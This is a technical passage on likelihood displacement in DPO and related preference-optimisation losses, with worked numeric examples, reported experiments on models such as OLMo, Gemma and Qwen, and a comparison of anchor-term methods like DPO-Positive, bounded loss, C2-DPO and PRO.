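The shift $c$ has an upper limit, because no probability can exceed one, but no lower limit. If both responses lose probability, other responses must gain it. Both couldn't lose probability in the earlier example, where only two responses were possible, but a language model can write countless others.

Fisch and colleagues show how far the probability of preferred responses can fall under DPO. They keep their two earlier assumptions (no response in more than one pair, a separate parameter for each response) and add that the reference model gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Under these assumptions, a model minimises the DPO loss exactly when the rejected responses have a total probability of zero, in the limit, and every preferred response has a probability above zero, however small. With 10,000 pairs, a model could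 give each preferred response a probability of one in a billion and put the remaining 99.999% on text that appears nowhere in the data. It would minimise the loss as well as a model that wrote only preferred responses.

This result identifies the models with the lowest loss, but not which of them training reaches. To study training, Fisch and colleagues use a bag-of-words model, in which each word has one score and the probability of a text depends only on how often each word occurs in it. Suppose the vocabulary is "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", the preferred text is "the cat sat" and the rejected text is "the dog sat". DPO raises the score of "cat", lowers the score of "dog" by the same amount and leaves the other two scores unchanged. This makes "cat" more likely at every position, and "the" and "sat" less likely.

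| Margin | "the cat sat" | "the dog sat" | "cat cat cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| 2 | 0.0207 | 0.0028 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.0086 | 0.0002 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.00004 | 0.000000002 | 0.96 |

Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model, training moves probability from the preferred text towards texts that repeat the word that most distinguishes the preferred text from the rejected one. They also prove that an upper bound on the preferred text's probability never rises during training. But the bound starts at 1, so the probability itself can rise at first. Here it rises until the margin reaches about 1.4.

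The likelihood of the preferred response falls fastest when the two responses are nearly the same. Stopping training early enough to limit this fall on similar pairs may therefore leave the model undertrained on distinct ones.

### Why a finite target doesn't settle the level

In the bag-of-words example, a squared loss would follow the same path as DPO but stop at its target margin. The preferred text would end up more likely than it started if the target were below about 2.9, but less likely if it were 4. A finite target can therefore limit the fall, but only by ending the path early, because the loss at a given margin is the same however likely the preferred text is.

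Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C-3DPO*, describe the problem as one equation for two unknowns. Their example uses label smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1/11$ and $\beta = 1$, which gives a target margin of $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The reference probabilities are 0.02 for the preferred response and 0.01 for the rejected one. The target is met whenever the preferred response is 20 times as likely as the rejected one. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 satisfy this, although both responses have become more likely. So do 0.001 and 0.00005, where both have become less likely. (The preprint gives the last figure as 0.0002, but that makes the ratio only 5.)

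Asadi and colleagues add that DPO without smoothing has the same freedom in practice, because developers stop training at some finite margin. Experiments also show that a target doesn't prevent displacement. Razin and colleagues repeated several of their tests with IPO instead of DPO and got similar results.

Guo and colleagues argue that DPO lets both log-ratios in a pair shift together because the training data include comparisons among only a small number of responses. They split the DPO loss into one part that rewards responses with high win rates and another that keeps all margins near zero. If the second part covered every possible pair of responses, its minimum would occur only when the trained model equalled the reference model. Ordinary DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs, so shifting both log-ratios by the same amount does not change the loss.

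The probabilities of both responses in a pair usually shift downwards, perhaps because fine-tuning on good answers has already made them far more likely than meaningless text. Further changes to the weights can easily disturb what the model has learned and lower both probabilities. Once the margin between the responses is wide, the loss provides almost no gradient to restore them.

### What one training step does

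The model's weights link the two responses, and that link determines which way they move. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of their log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small gradient step on one pair moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$, which changes the log-probabilities by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) \approx k\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l \mid x) \approx k\left(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\right)$$

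where $k$ is the learning rate times $\beta|f'(u)|$. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive this for DPO, and the same algebra applies to any margin loss whose slope is negative. The margin grows by $k\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. The preferred response nevertheless loses probability when

$$g_w \cdot g_l > \|g_w\|^2, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \cos\varphi > \frac{\|g_w\|}{\|g_l\|}$$

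where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. This requires similar directions and a longer gradient for the rejected response. Suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine is 0.6. The preferred response's log-probability then falls by $0.2k$ and the rejected one's by $2.8k$. If the cosine is 0.4, the preferred response gains $0.2k$ instead. If $g_w$ is the longer gradient, the preferred response always gains.

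The shape of the loss affects the step only through $k$. For a single pair, the logistic, squared and sigmoid losses all move the preferred response in the same direction from the same starting point, as long as their slopes are negative. The squared loss reverses the step once the margin passes its target, so for a pair that meets the condition above, the preferred response would regain some probability as the margin shrank. With many pairs, the shape also determines how much each pair contributes to the shared weights.

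Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities while training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. The term $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ changed from positive to negative, as the formula predicts.

The preferred response's log-probability always changes more favourably than the rejected one's. They go further and claim the same of its probability, but that is not always true. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, if the preferred response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the preferred response's probability falls by about $0.1k$ and the rejected one's by only about $0.003k$.

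### Similar internal representations

Razin and colleagues argue that the preferred response becomes less likely when the model represents the two responses similarly. At each position, a language model turns the preceding text into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, the unembedding, and the token's score is the dot product of the two vectors. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

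When the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, with unembeddings $W_w$ and $W_l$ respectively, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$. The score of any other token $z$ therefore changes in proportion to $W_z \cdot (W_w - W_l)$. If the two responses have similar meanings, most of what their unembeddings share cancels in the subtraction. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning, and may match a token with the opposite meaning better than it matches the preferred token.

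A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the preferred response is "No", with unembedding (−1, 1), and the rejected response is "Never", with unembedding (−2, −1). A third token, "Yes", has unembedding (1, 1). The difference between the first two unembeddings is (1, 2). Adding this difference to the hidden state raises the score of "No" by 1 and lowers the score of "Never" by 4, but raises the score of "Yes" by 3. If "No", "Never" and "Yes" start with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, they end with 0.535, 0.0002 and 0.465. The margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 5 nats, but both have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to "Yes".

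Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and a question about whether the model agreed with it. They first fine-tuned each model to answer with the preferred token, then did ten DPO runs, each on a single randomly chosen prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
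|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | variants of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.77 | variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | variants of "no", "yes" and "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | variants of "sure", "maybe", "no", "never" |

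When the pair was "Yes" and "No", probability moved mainly to other ways of writing "yes", which differ only in capital letters or a leading space but are separate tokens to the model. This shift does little harm. When the two tokens had similar meanings, probability also moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

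Displacement can occur without limited model capacity, long responses, interference between training examples, or initial fine-tuning, although earlier work attributed it to these factors and they may make it worse. It occurred in training on a single prompt with one-token responses, where there are no other examples to interfere and no long responses. It also occurred in models that had not gone through the initial fine-tuning.

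For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings at all token positions. Let $S_w$ be the sum for the preferred response and $S_l$ the sum for the rejected one. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition from the single training step, with sums of embeddings in place of gradients. It comes from a theory that treats the hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one directly. The exact result weights every dot product by a coefficient between −2 and 2, but the score uses 1 for all of them because the coefficients are mostly positive in real models. The CHES score comes from the theory's extension to outputs longer than one token, although Jian and colleagues describe the theory as limited to single-token outputs.

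The CHES score predicted displacement well. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each subset separately. The preferred responses' log-probabilities fell more in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor the similarity of the final hidden embeddings predicted the fall.

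Some of the score's predictive power may come from the length of the rejected response. Almost all dot products between hidden embeddings are positive in current models, so a longer rejected response adds positive terms and raises the score. High-scoring pairs did tend to have longer rejected responses. Razin and colleagues used a length-normalised version of the score when they later filtered data.

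Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also connect displacement with similar pairs, but they select pairs to which the reference model gives similar likelihoods. Similar likelihoods don't imply similar content or wording. Texts with opposite meanings can have equal log-probabilities, and a single improbable word can make the log-probabilities of near-identical texts unequal. Their evidence therefore doesn't directly test the CHES account.

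### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute likelihood displacement to the squeezing effect, which occurs when training pushes down the probability of a response that is already unlikely. Displacement is the fall in the preferred response's probability, and squeezing is one possible cause, although *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

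The effect comes from the softmax. A unit gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one output reduces that output's score by one minus its probability, and raises each other output's score by its own probability. Another output with a probability of 0.70 therefore gains 0.70, while one with a probability of 0.10 gains 0.10. The next table shows the result for four outputs when the step lowers either the least likely or the most likely one.

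| Output | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.804 | 0.597 |
| B | 0.19 | 0.131 | 0.264 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.063 | 0.127 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Pushing down D frees only 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.104, most of it from B and C. If C were the preferred response, it would have lost more than a third of its probability even though the step targeted D. Pushing down A instead makes all the other outputs more likely. Training against a rejected response is therefore most harmful when the model was already very unlikely to write it.

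DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which can cancel the squeezing effect completely. If both responses share a softmax and each has an independent score, a DPO step raises the preferred response's score by 1, lowers the rejected one's by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The preferred response must then gain probability. Squeezing in this simple form therefore can't explain the single-token experiments of Razin and colleagues, where both tokens follow the same prompt and so share a softmax.

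A drop in the preferred response's likelihood is more plausible when responses are long. After the first word on which the two responses differ, the model predicts their tokens from different preceding text, so training raises the preferred tokens and lowers the rejected ones in different probability distributions. Lowering a rejected token that is already unlikely can then shift probability towards the most likely continuation at that point. Because the model uses the same weights for both texts, the same shift can happen at similar positions in the preferred response and make some of its tokens less likely.

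*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", meaning rejected responses that the model already separates well from the preferred ones. DPO reduces its push on such pairs as the margin grows, but often not by enough. The reduction also starts late because every pair begins at a margin of zero, so even a rejected response that was already very unlikely under the reference model gets the full initial push.

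*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* gives a more geometric account, in which the downward push on rejected responses makes the model's prediction errors grow fastest in directions where the loss curves most sharply. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the simplified model behind the squeezing analysis to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and uses it to identify harmful tokens before an update. This suggests that the mechanism applies to downward pushes in general, not only to those in DPO.

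Jian and colleagues tested whether the most likely output gains probability during DPO training. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then used the five most likely correct answers as preferred responses and five incorrect ones as rejected responses. They left the model's single most likely answer out of both groups. During training, the rejected answers lost probability and the left-out answer gained it, even though it was never labelled as preferred.

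The preferred answers also gained probability, so this experiment shows where some of the probability goes but doesn't show displacement. It also covers only one arithmetic question. Jian and colleagues state a general theorem that when the preferred response becomes less likely, probability flows mainly to the most likely output, but the formula for a single step doesn't guarantee this. The change in any third response's log-probability is proportional to $g_z \cdot (g_w - g_l)$, where $g_z$ is the gradient of that log-probability. Whether the third response gains therefore depends on its similarity to the preferred and rejected responses as well as on its probability.

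### Faster suppression of the rejected response

Feng and colleagues inferred the faster suppression of rejected responses from the ratio of the loss's derivatives. They use this to explain why DPO depends heavily on how well the initial fine-tuning went and why models trained with DPO have trouble learning to produce the preferred responses. Their study is theoretical and leaves experiments to future work. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) derives the same ratio as Ma and colleagues. As explained earlier, such ratios don't show how fast the probabilities change when training adjusts shared weights.

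*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) makes a better argument by treating the loss as a function of both probabilities. In its example, the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the preferred response and 0.1 for the rejected one. Raising the preferred response to 0.9 adds only 0.8 nats to the margin. Lowering the rejected response to 0.001 adds 4.6 nats, although the probability changes by much less. The loss is therefore lowest wherever the rejected response has almost no probability, whatever the preferred response's probability.

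In one experiment, researchers trained models on a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which never appeared in the data. They report that the rejected responses dominated DPO training, which can make the responses missing from the data more likely.

This account explains why the margin can grow mainly through the rejected response. On its own, it doesn't explain why the preferred response should become less likely, because lowering the rejected response's probability from 0.1 to 0.001 widens the margin even if the preferred response's probability stays at 0.4. The contrast is also weaker for long responses, which usually start far below the upper limit on their log-ratios.

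The lengths of the gradients may explain why the preferred response becomes less likely. Its probability falls when $\cos\varphi > \|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$, where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\varphi$ is the angle between them. With respect to the logits, the gradient of a token's log-probability has a length of at most 0.14 if the token has a probability of 0.9, but about 1.3 if the token has a probability of 0.01 and competes with one at 0.9. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes their tokens likely, which shortens their gradients, while DPO makes the rejected tokens unlikely, which lengthens theirs. Both changes reduce $\|g_w\|/\|g_l\|$ and so make the condition easier to satisfy.

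This would fit the run in which the preferred response's likelihood first rose, then fell, and it gives some support to the link Feng and colleagues draw with the initial fine-tuning. But it is an inference from a single softmax, and gradients with respect to a large model's weights may behave differently.

Guo and colleagues list similarity, squeezing and unequal suppression as separate explanations, but all three can apply at once. When the preferred and rejected responses have similar representations, their gradients align. The rejected response's gradient also grows larger as that response becomes less likely, and squeezing helps explain why the model's most likely output often gains probability. The evidence is strongest for similarity, because the CHES score predicted in advance which pairs would cause displacement.

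### When the fall does harm

The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment in which Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, which both models already did most of the time. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a reward model determined which was preferred. They used 85% of the prompts for DPO training and the rest for testing.

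Training was meant to raise the models' refusal rates, but on the training prompts Gemma's fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar falls on the test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain this, because none of the training data rewarded helpfulness.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Much of the DPO training therefore pushed the model to favour one refusal over a very similar one, much like favouring "No" over "Never". Refusals became less likely and harmful answers more likely. The refusal rate fell when the model was trained only on pairs of refusals, and also when it was trained only on pairs of non-refusals.

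Two further runs support the explanation. Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores avoided the drop in likelihood, as did training on human-labelled responses from a varied set of models. The second comparison is less conclusive because those responses differed in source and labelling as well as in similarity.

These results complicate the advice to draw pairs from the reference model. These pairs keep the log-ratios reliable, but a reference model that nearly always refuses will produce many pairs of near-identical refusals.

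Displacement doesn't always cause such damage. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved many models' ability to follow instructions, so the fall is probably often benign in that setting. Asadi and colleagues designed a method to prevent both probabilities from collapsing, but observed that raising the preferred response's probability doesn't always give the best model. In their experience, the best models usually assigned a higher probability to some answers that weren't in the data than they had before training. They report this as an observation and call for a systematic study of which unseen answers become more likely.

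The RLHF objective gives a reason to expect this. Rearranging the earlier formula for the reward gives the preferred response's log-ratio at the optimum:

$$a_w = \frac{r(x, y_w)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

The optimal model should give a response a lower probability than the reference model does whenever the response's reward is below $\beta \log Z(x)$, a kind of average reward for the reference model's responses that gives extra weight to the best ones. A preferred response only has to be better than the rejected one, so it can easily be worse than what the reference model usually writes and have a reward below this average.

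Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.1 and a third response 0.8, with $\beta = 1$. The preferred response has a reward of 1 and the rejected one 0. If the third response has a reward of 2, the optimal model lowers the preferred response's probability to 0.04 and raises the third's to 0.94. If the third response's reward is −2 instead, the preferred response rises to 0.57 and the third falls to 0.23. The correct margin between the preferred and rejected responses is 1 nat in both cases, so a margin loss on that pair can't determine whether the preferred response's probability should rise or fall.

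## Controlling the preferred response's own probability

Anchor terms, which depend on the probability of a single response, can keep the preferred response's probability from falling, limit how far training lowers the rejected response's probability, or fix the level of both. Replacing the KL divergence in the RLHF objective can have a similar effect without an added term.

Two of the earlier examples, both with a margin of 5 nats, show what each control does. The "rising pair" has log-ratios of +3 and −2, and the "displaced pair" has log-ratios of −20 and −25. At β = 0.1, DPO gives both pairs the same loss, 0.474, and the same upward push on the preferred response, 0.038.

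### A floor under the preferred response

Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of a target response. The simplest anchor term does this for the preferred response during preference training, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$f(u) - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

Cho and colleagues credit this addition to three groups that published it in 2024, including Pang and colleagues. The supervised term in SLiC has a similar form.

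The term adds an upward push of $\alpha$ on the preferred response's log-probability, whatever its current value. At $\alpha = 1$, the added push is 1 both in the displaced pair, where the preferred response has lost 20 nats, and in the rising pair, where it has gained 3. The term reaches its minimum only when the preferred response has a probability of one, so it pushes upward constantly rather than acting as a floor.

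With the common settings $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this force is 20 times DPO's initial push of 0.05. DPO's push also fades as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ stays the same, so Cho and colleagues warn that the supervised term can dominate training. Their comparison assumes that the term uses the log-probability of the whole response. If the training code averages over tokens instead, $\alpha = 1$ adds only 0.005 for a response of 200 tokens, a tenth of DPO's initial push. A published value of $\alpha$ is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the code sums or averages over tokens.

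The anchor term's weight $\alpha$ can be too large as well as too small. In the earlier example, both responses lost probability under DPO (gradients of length 1 and 2, with a cosine of 0.6). With the anchor term, the first step at β = 0.1 changes the preferred log-probability in proportion to $-0.01 + \alpha$ and the rejected one in proportion to $-0.14 + 1.2\alpha$. The preferred response gains probability if $\alpha$ is above 0.01. Above about 0.12, the rejected response gains too, because the two gradients point in similar directions. Above 0.65, the rejected response gains more than the preferred one, so the margin shrinks.

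DPO-Positive, by Pal and colleagues (2024), uses a one-sided penalty instead. It subtracts from the margin whatever the preferred response has lost relative to the reference model, times a weight $\lambda$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_w - a_l - \lambda \max(0, -a_w)\,]\big)$$

In the rising pair, the penalty is zero, so the loss is the same as under DPO. In the displaced pair with $\lambda = 1$, the penalty lowers the margin inside the brackets from 5 to −15. This raises the loss from 0.474 to 1.70 and the push on the preferred response from 0.038 to 0.164. The penalty is zero again once the preferred response returns to its reference probability, so only the margin loss can raise it further.

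This floor is soft because a large enough fall in the rejected response's probability can offset the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, each nat that the preferred response loses lowers the margin by two nats, yet log-ratios of −20 for the preferred response and −45 for the rejected one give the same loss as +3 and −2. Cho and colleagues point out that the loss can still approach its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero while the preferred response keeps some probability.

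The penalty also has no effect until the preferred response's probability falls below its reference level. If the margin loss keeps lowering the probability past that level and the penalty keeps raising it again, it will stay close to the reference. Something like this happened in Cho and colleagues' toy task. Under DPO-Positive, one preferred response stayed almost exactly at its reference probability while the rejected one became less likely, and responses absent from the data gained probability.

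### Limits on the rejected side

The bounded loss that Cho and colleagues propose restricts how much of the margin can come from the rejected response. It replaces the trained model's probability of that response with a mixture, a share $\omega$ from the trained model and a share $1 - \omega$ from the reference model. In terms of log-ratios, the margin becomes

$$a_w - \log\left(\omega\, e^{a_l} + 1 - \omega\right)$$

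With $\omega = 0.5$, the second term never falls below $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. The rejected response can therefore add at most 0.69 nats to the margin, however unlikely it becomes, and the rest has to come from the preferred response. The bounded margin is 3.6 for the rising pair and −19.3 for the displaced pair, so the losses are 0.53 and 2.07.

This gives the preferred response a floor. At the start of training both log-ratios are zero and so is the bounded margin. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the bounded margin never becomes negative, and therefore

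$$a_w \;\ge\; \log\left(\omega\, e^{a_l} + 1 - \omega\right) \;\ge\; \log(1 - \omega)$$

The preferred response therefore keeps at least a fraction $1 - \omega$ of its reference probability, or half when $\omega = 0.5$.

Cho and colleagues prove this for a dataset with a single pair, and the result weakens quickly as pairs are added. Training lowers the average loss, so the loss on one pair can rise while the loss on another falls. With two pairs at β = 0.1, if one loss drops almost to zero, the other can double to 1.39 without raising the average. The log-probability of the preferred response in that second pair could then fall by up to 11.7 nats, making the response about 120,000 times less likely.

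The bounded loss also weakens the downward push on the rejected response as that response becomes less likely. With $\omega = 0.5$, the downward push starts at half the strength of the upward push on the preferred response. It falls to 12% of the upward push when the rejected response has lost 2 nats, and to under 1% when it has lost 5. Pushing down responses that are already unlikely causes the squeezing effect, so this weakening may matter more in practice than the guarantee. The loss does not limit how far the preferred response's probability can rise, and for a single pair it is lowest when that probability is one.

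Cho and colleagues compared likelihoods by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses. The log-likelihood term, with $\alpha = 1$, pushed the probability of preferred responses towards one and that of rejected responses towards zero, and the trained model ended up far from the reference model in KL divergence. DPO-Positive and the bounded loss moved the probabilities in the same directions but by less, and both stayed close to the reference. Training for 100 epochs on so little data encourages memorisation, so the differences would probably be smaller in a run of normal length.

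To assess quality, they trained models on full datasets and tested them on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with log-likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
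| Bounded loss, $\omega = 0.5$ | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

The bounded loss ranks first in every column, but each figure comes from a single run by its designers. IFEval has 541 prompts, which gives a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points in a model's accuracy, about as large as the bounded loss's lead over DPO. The results don't show whether the log-likelihood term or DPO-Positive works better. Each method adds one setting to tune. Cho and colleagues found that the bounded loss beat DPO at every $\omega$ they tried, which suggests that $\omega$ needs less tuning than $\alpha$.

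Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, protect the rejected response token by token. A rejected response is often fluent and partly correct, and they argue that pushing down all its tokens can damage the model's grammar and reasoning. Their penalty for a token $t$ in the rejected response is

$$0.1 \times \text{softplus}\big(-\log \pi(t) - 1.25\big)^{2.5}, \qquad \text{softplus}(x) = \log(1 + e^x)$$

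where $\pi(t)$ is the token's probability given the text before it. The penalty is 0.004 for a token with a probability of 0.9, 2.1 at a probability of 0.01 and 18 at 0.0001.

SLIME also has a log-likelihood term for the preferred response, with a weight of 0.1, and a margin term, but uses no reference model. The margin is the preferred response's average log-probability per token minus the rejected response's, and the margin term switches off once this reaches 1.5 nats. When the margin is zero, the margin term lowers the probability of rejected tokens and a separate penalty raises it. The two effects balance at a token probability of about 1.6%, and rejected tokens below that gain probability.

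Because the penalty depends only on a token's current probability, it also applies to tokens that were improbable before training. If a rejected response contains a spelling mistake that the model would make one time in 10,000, SLIME makes the mistake more likely. A penalty relative to a reference model would avoid this, but it would require a second model, which SLIME doesn't use.

Afanasyev and Iov report no likelihoods, so their results don't show directly whether SLIME prevents displacement. They measured answer quality on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers from 1 to 10, SLIME beat DPO on all three models, by 5.49 to 4.92 on Llama 3.2, 5.93 to 5.30 on Qwen 3 and 6.15 to 5.15 on Gemma 3. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, SLIME scored higher than DPO on Qwen and Gemma but lower on Llama (9.7 against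 11.1).

On Gemma, removing the log-likelihood term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, and removing the token penalty lowered it to 5.74. Only the first drop is convincing. When Afanasyev and Iov varied the penalty's exponent from 1 to 3, the score moved between 5.66 and 6.15 in no clear order, so the second drop, of about 0.4, could be noise. The full loss has eight settings, including the weights of its three terms, and they list the need to tune them as a limitation.

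### Fixing the level of the pair

A target margin gives one equation for two unknown probabilities, and C2-DPO adds another. Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, a later version of their C-3DPO preprint, propose two constraints that keep the pair as a whole at its reference level:

$$a_w + a_l = 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

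The logarithmic constraint (left) makes the preferred response's log-probability rise by as much as the rejected response's falls. The identity constraint (right) keeps the sum of their probabilities constant.

In the earlier example, the reference probabilities were 0.02 and 0.01, and the target made the preferred response 20 times as likely as the rejected one. The logarithmic constraint then gives probabilities of 0.063 and 0.0032, and the identity constraint gives 0.029 and 0.0014. The two constraints' results differ far more for long responses. If both responses start equally likely, the preferred one can gain at most 0.69 nats under the identity constraint, because its added probability comes only from the rejected one. Under the logarithmic constraint, it gains half the margin, whatever the margin is.

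In practice Asadi and colleagues add a penalty instead of enforcing the constraint exactly. For the logarithmic version, the loss is

$$f(u) + \lambda\,(a_w + a_l)^2$$

With the paper's value of $\lambda = 0.0002$, the penalty is 0.0002 for the rising pair. For the displaced pair it is 0.405, which nearly doubles the loss. The penalty also applies when both responses gain probability, and when the rejected response loses more than the preferred one gains.

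Two related methods give each response its own target. As Asadi and colleagues describe it, Cal-DPO adds squared penalties to the DPO loss that pull $\beta a_w$ towards ½ and $\beta a_l$ towards −½, so at β = 0.1 the targets for $a_w$ and $a_l$ are +5 and −5 nats. SPPO uses only the penalties. In the IFEval tests by Cho and colleagues, SPPO scored 26.57 on the small model, slightly ahead of DPO-Positive.

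Asadi and colleagues show that the sum of the two log-ratios falls steeply under DPO. Their penalty acts directly on this sum, but they compare methods by the quality of their answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on UltraFeedback, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged its answers to 200 prompts. The logarithmic versions had higher win rates against DPO than the identity versions did, but all versions used the same $\lambda$, so a better value for the identity constraint might narrow this gap. The logarithmic versions also scored higher on MT-Bench than DPO, DPO-Positive, Cal-DPO and SPPO. In a summarisation task, the method improved on DPO mainly when the models sampled at higher temperatures, which make their output more random.

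C2-DPO requires a value for $\lambda$ and a choice of constraint. The penalty can also use the absolute deviation instead of its square.

Guo and colleagues reach a similar control through their split of the DPO loss into two parts. For a single pair, the split is

$$f(u) = -\frac{u}{2} + \frac{f(u) + f(-u)}{2}$$

The first part is linear, so every extra nat of margin lowers it by the same amount. The second is the regulariser, which is lowest at $u = 0$. Apart from a constant, it is the KL divergence between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability $\sigma(u)$. For either example pair, the two parts are −0.25 and 0.724, which sum to 0.474.

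Averaged over all comparisons, the linear part becomes $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[s(y) \log \pi(y)]$, where $s(y)$ is the response's win rate minus one half. Only this part needs preference labels, so the regulariser can also compare labelled responses with unrated text. That comparison determines the labelled responses' own probabilities.

Computing the regulariser over every possible response is infeasible, so proximalized preference optimisation (PRO) groups all unlabelled responses into a single "hyper response". Its probability is what remains after subtracting those of the labelled responses, $1 - \pi(y_w \mid x) - \pi(y_l \mid x)$, so computing it requires no extra sampling.

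In the version for preference pairs, PRO is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons in which each labelled response ties with the hyper response. For long responses, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly one under both models, so its log-ratio is zero. Up to a constant factor, the loss then simplifies to

$$f(\beta\rho) + \frac{1 - \eta}{\eta}\Big[f(\beta a_w) + f(-\beta a_w) + f(\beta a_l) + f(-\beta a_l)\Big]$$

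where $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the regulariser's weight on labelled responses. The bracket consists of two anchor terms, each lowest when its response has its reference probability. With $\eta = 0.5$ and β = 0.1, the whole loss is lowest at log-ratios of +5.3 and −5.3. With $\eta = 0.9$, these become +13.3 and −13.3. PRO therefore gives the logistic loss a finite target margin and settles how the two responses share it.

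The table compares these controls on the two example pairs, at β = 0.1. A positive number means an upward push on the response's log-probability. The PRO numbers come from the simplified loss.

| Loss | Preferred at +3 | Preferred at −20 | Rejected at −25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.038 | 0.038 | −0.038 |
| With log-likelihood term, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.038 | 1.038 | −0.038 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.038 | 0.164 | −0.082 |
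| Bounded loss, $\omega = 0.5$ | 0.041 | 0.087 | 0.000 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic, $\lambda = 0.0002$ | 0.037 | 0.056 | −0.020 |
| PRO, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.023 | 0.114 | 0.047 |

DPO-Positive is the only one of these methods that pushes the rejected response down harder than DPO does in the displaced pair. Its penalty makes the pair look badly ranked, so the logistic loss widens the margin by pushing the preferred response up and the rejected one down. PRO instead pushes both responses back up.

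PRO assumes the tie with the hyper response rather than taking it from raters' judgements. This assumption ranks preferred responses above typical unseen text and rejected responses below it. When the reference model usually writes better answers than the preferred response, the RLHF optimum would lower the preferred response's probability, but PRO raises it.

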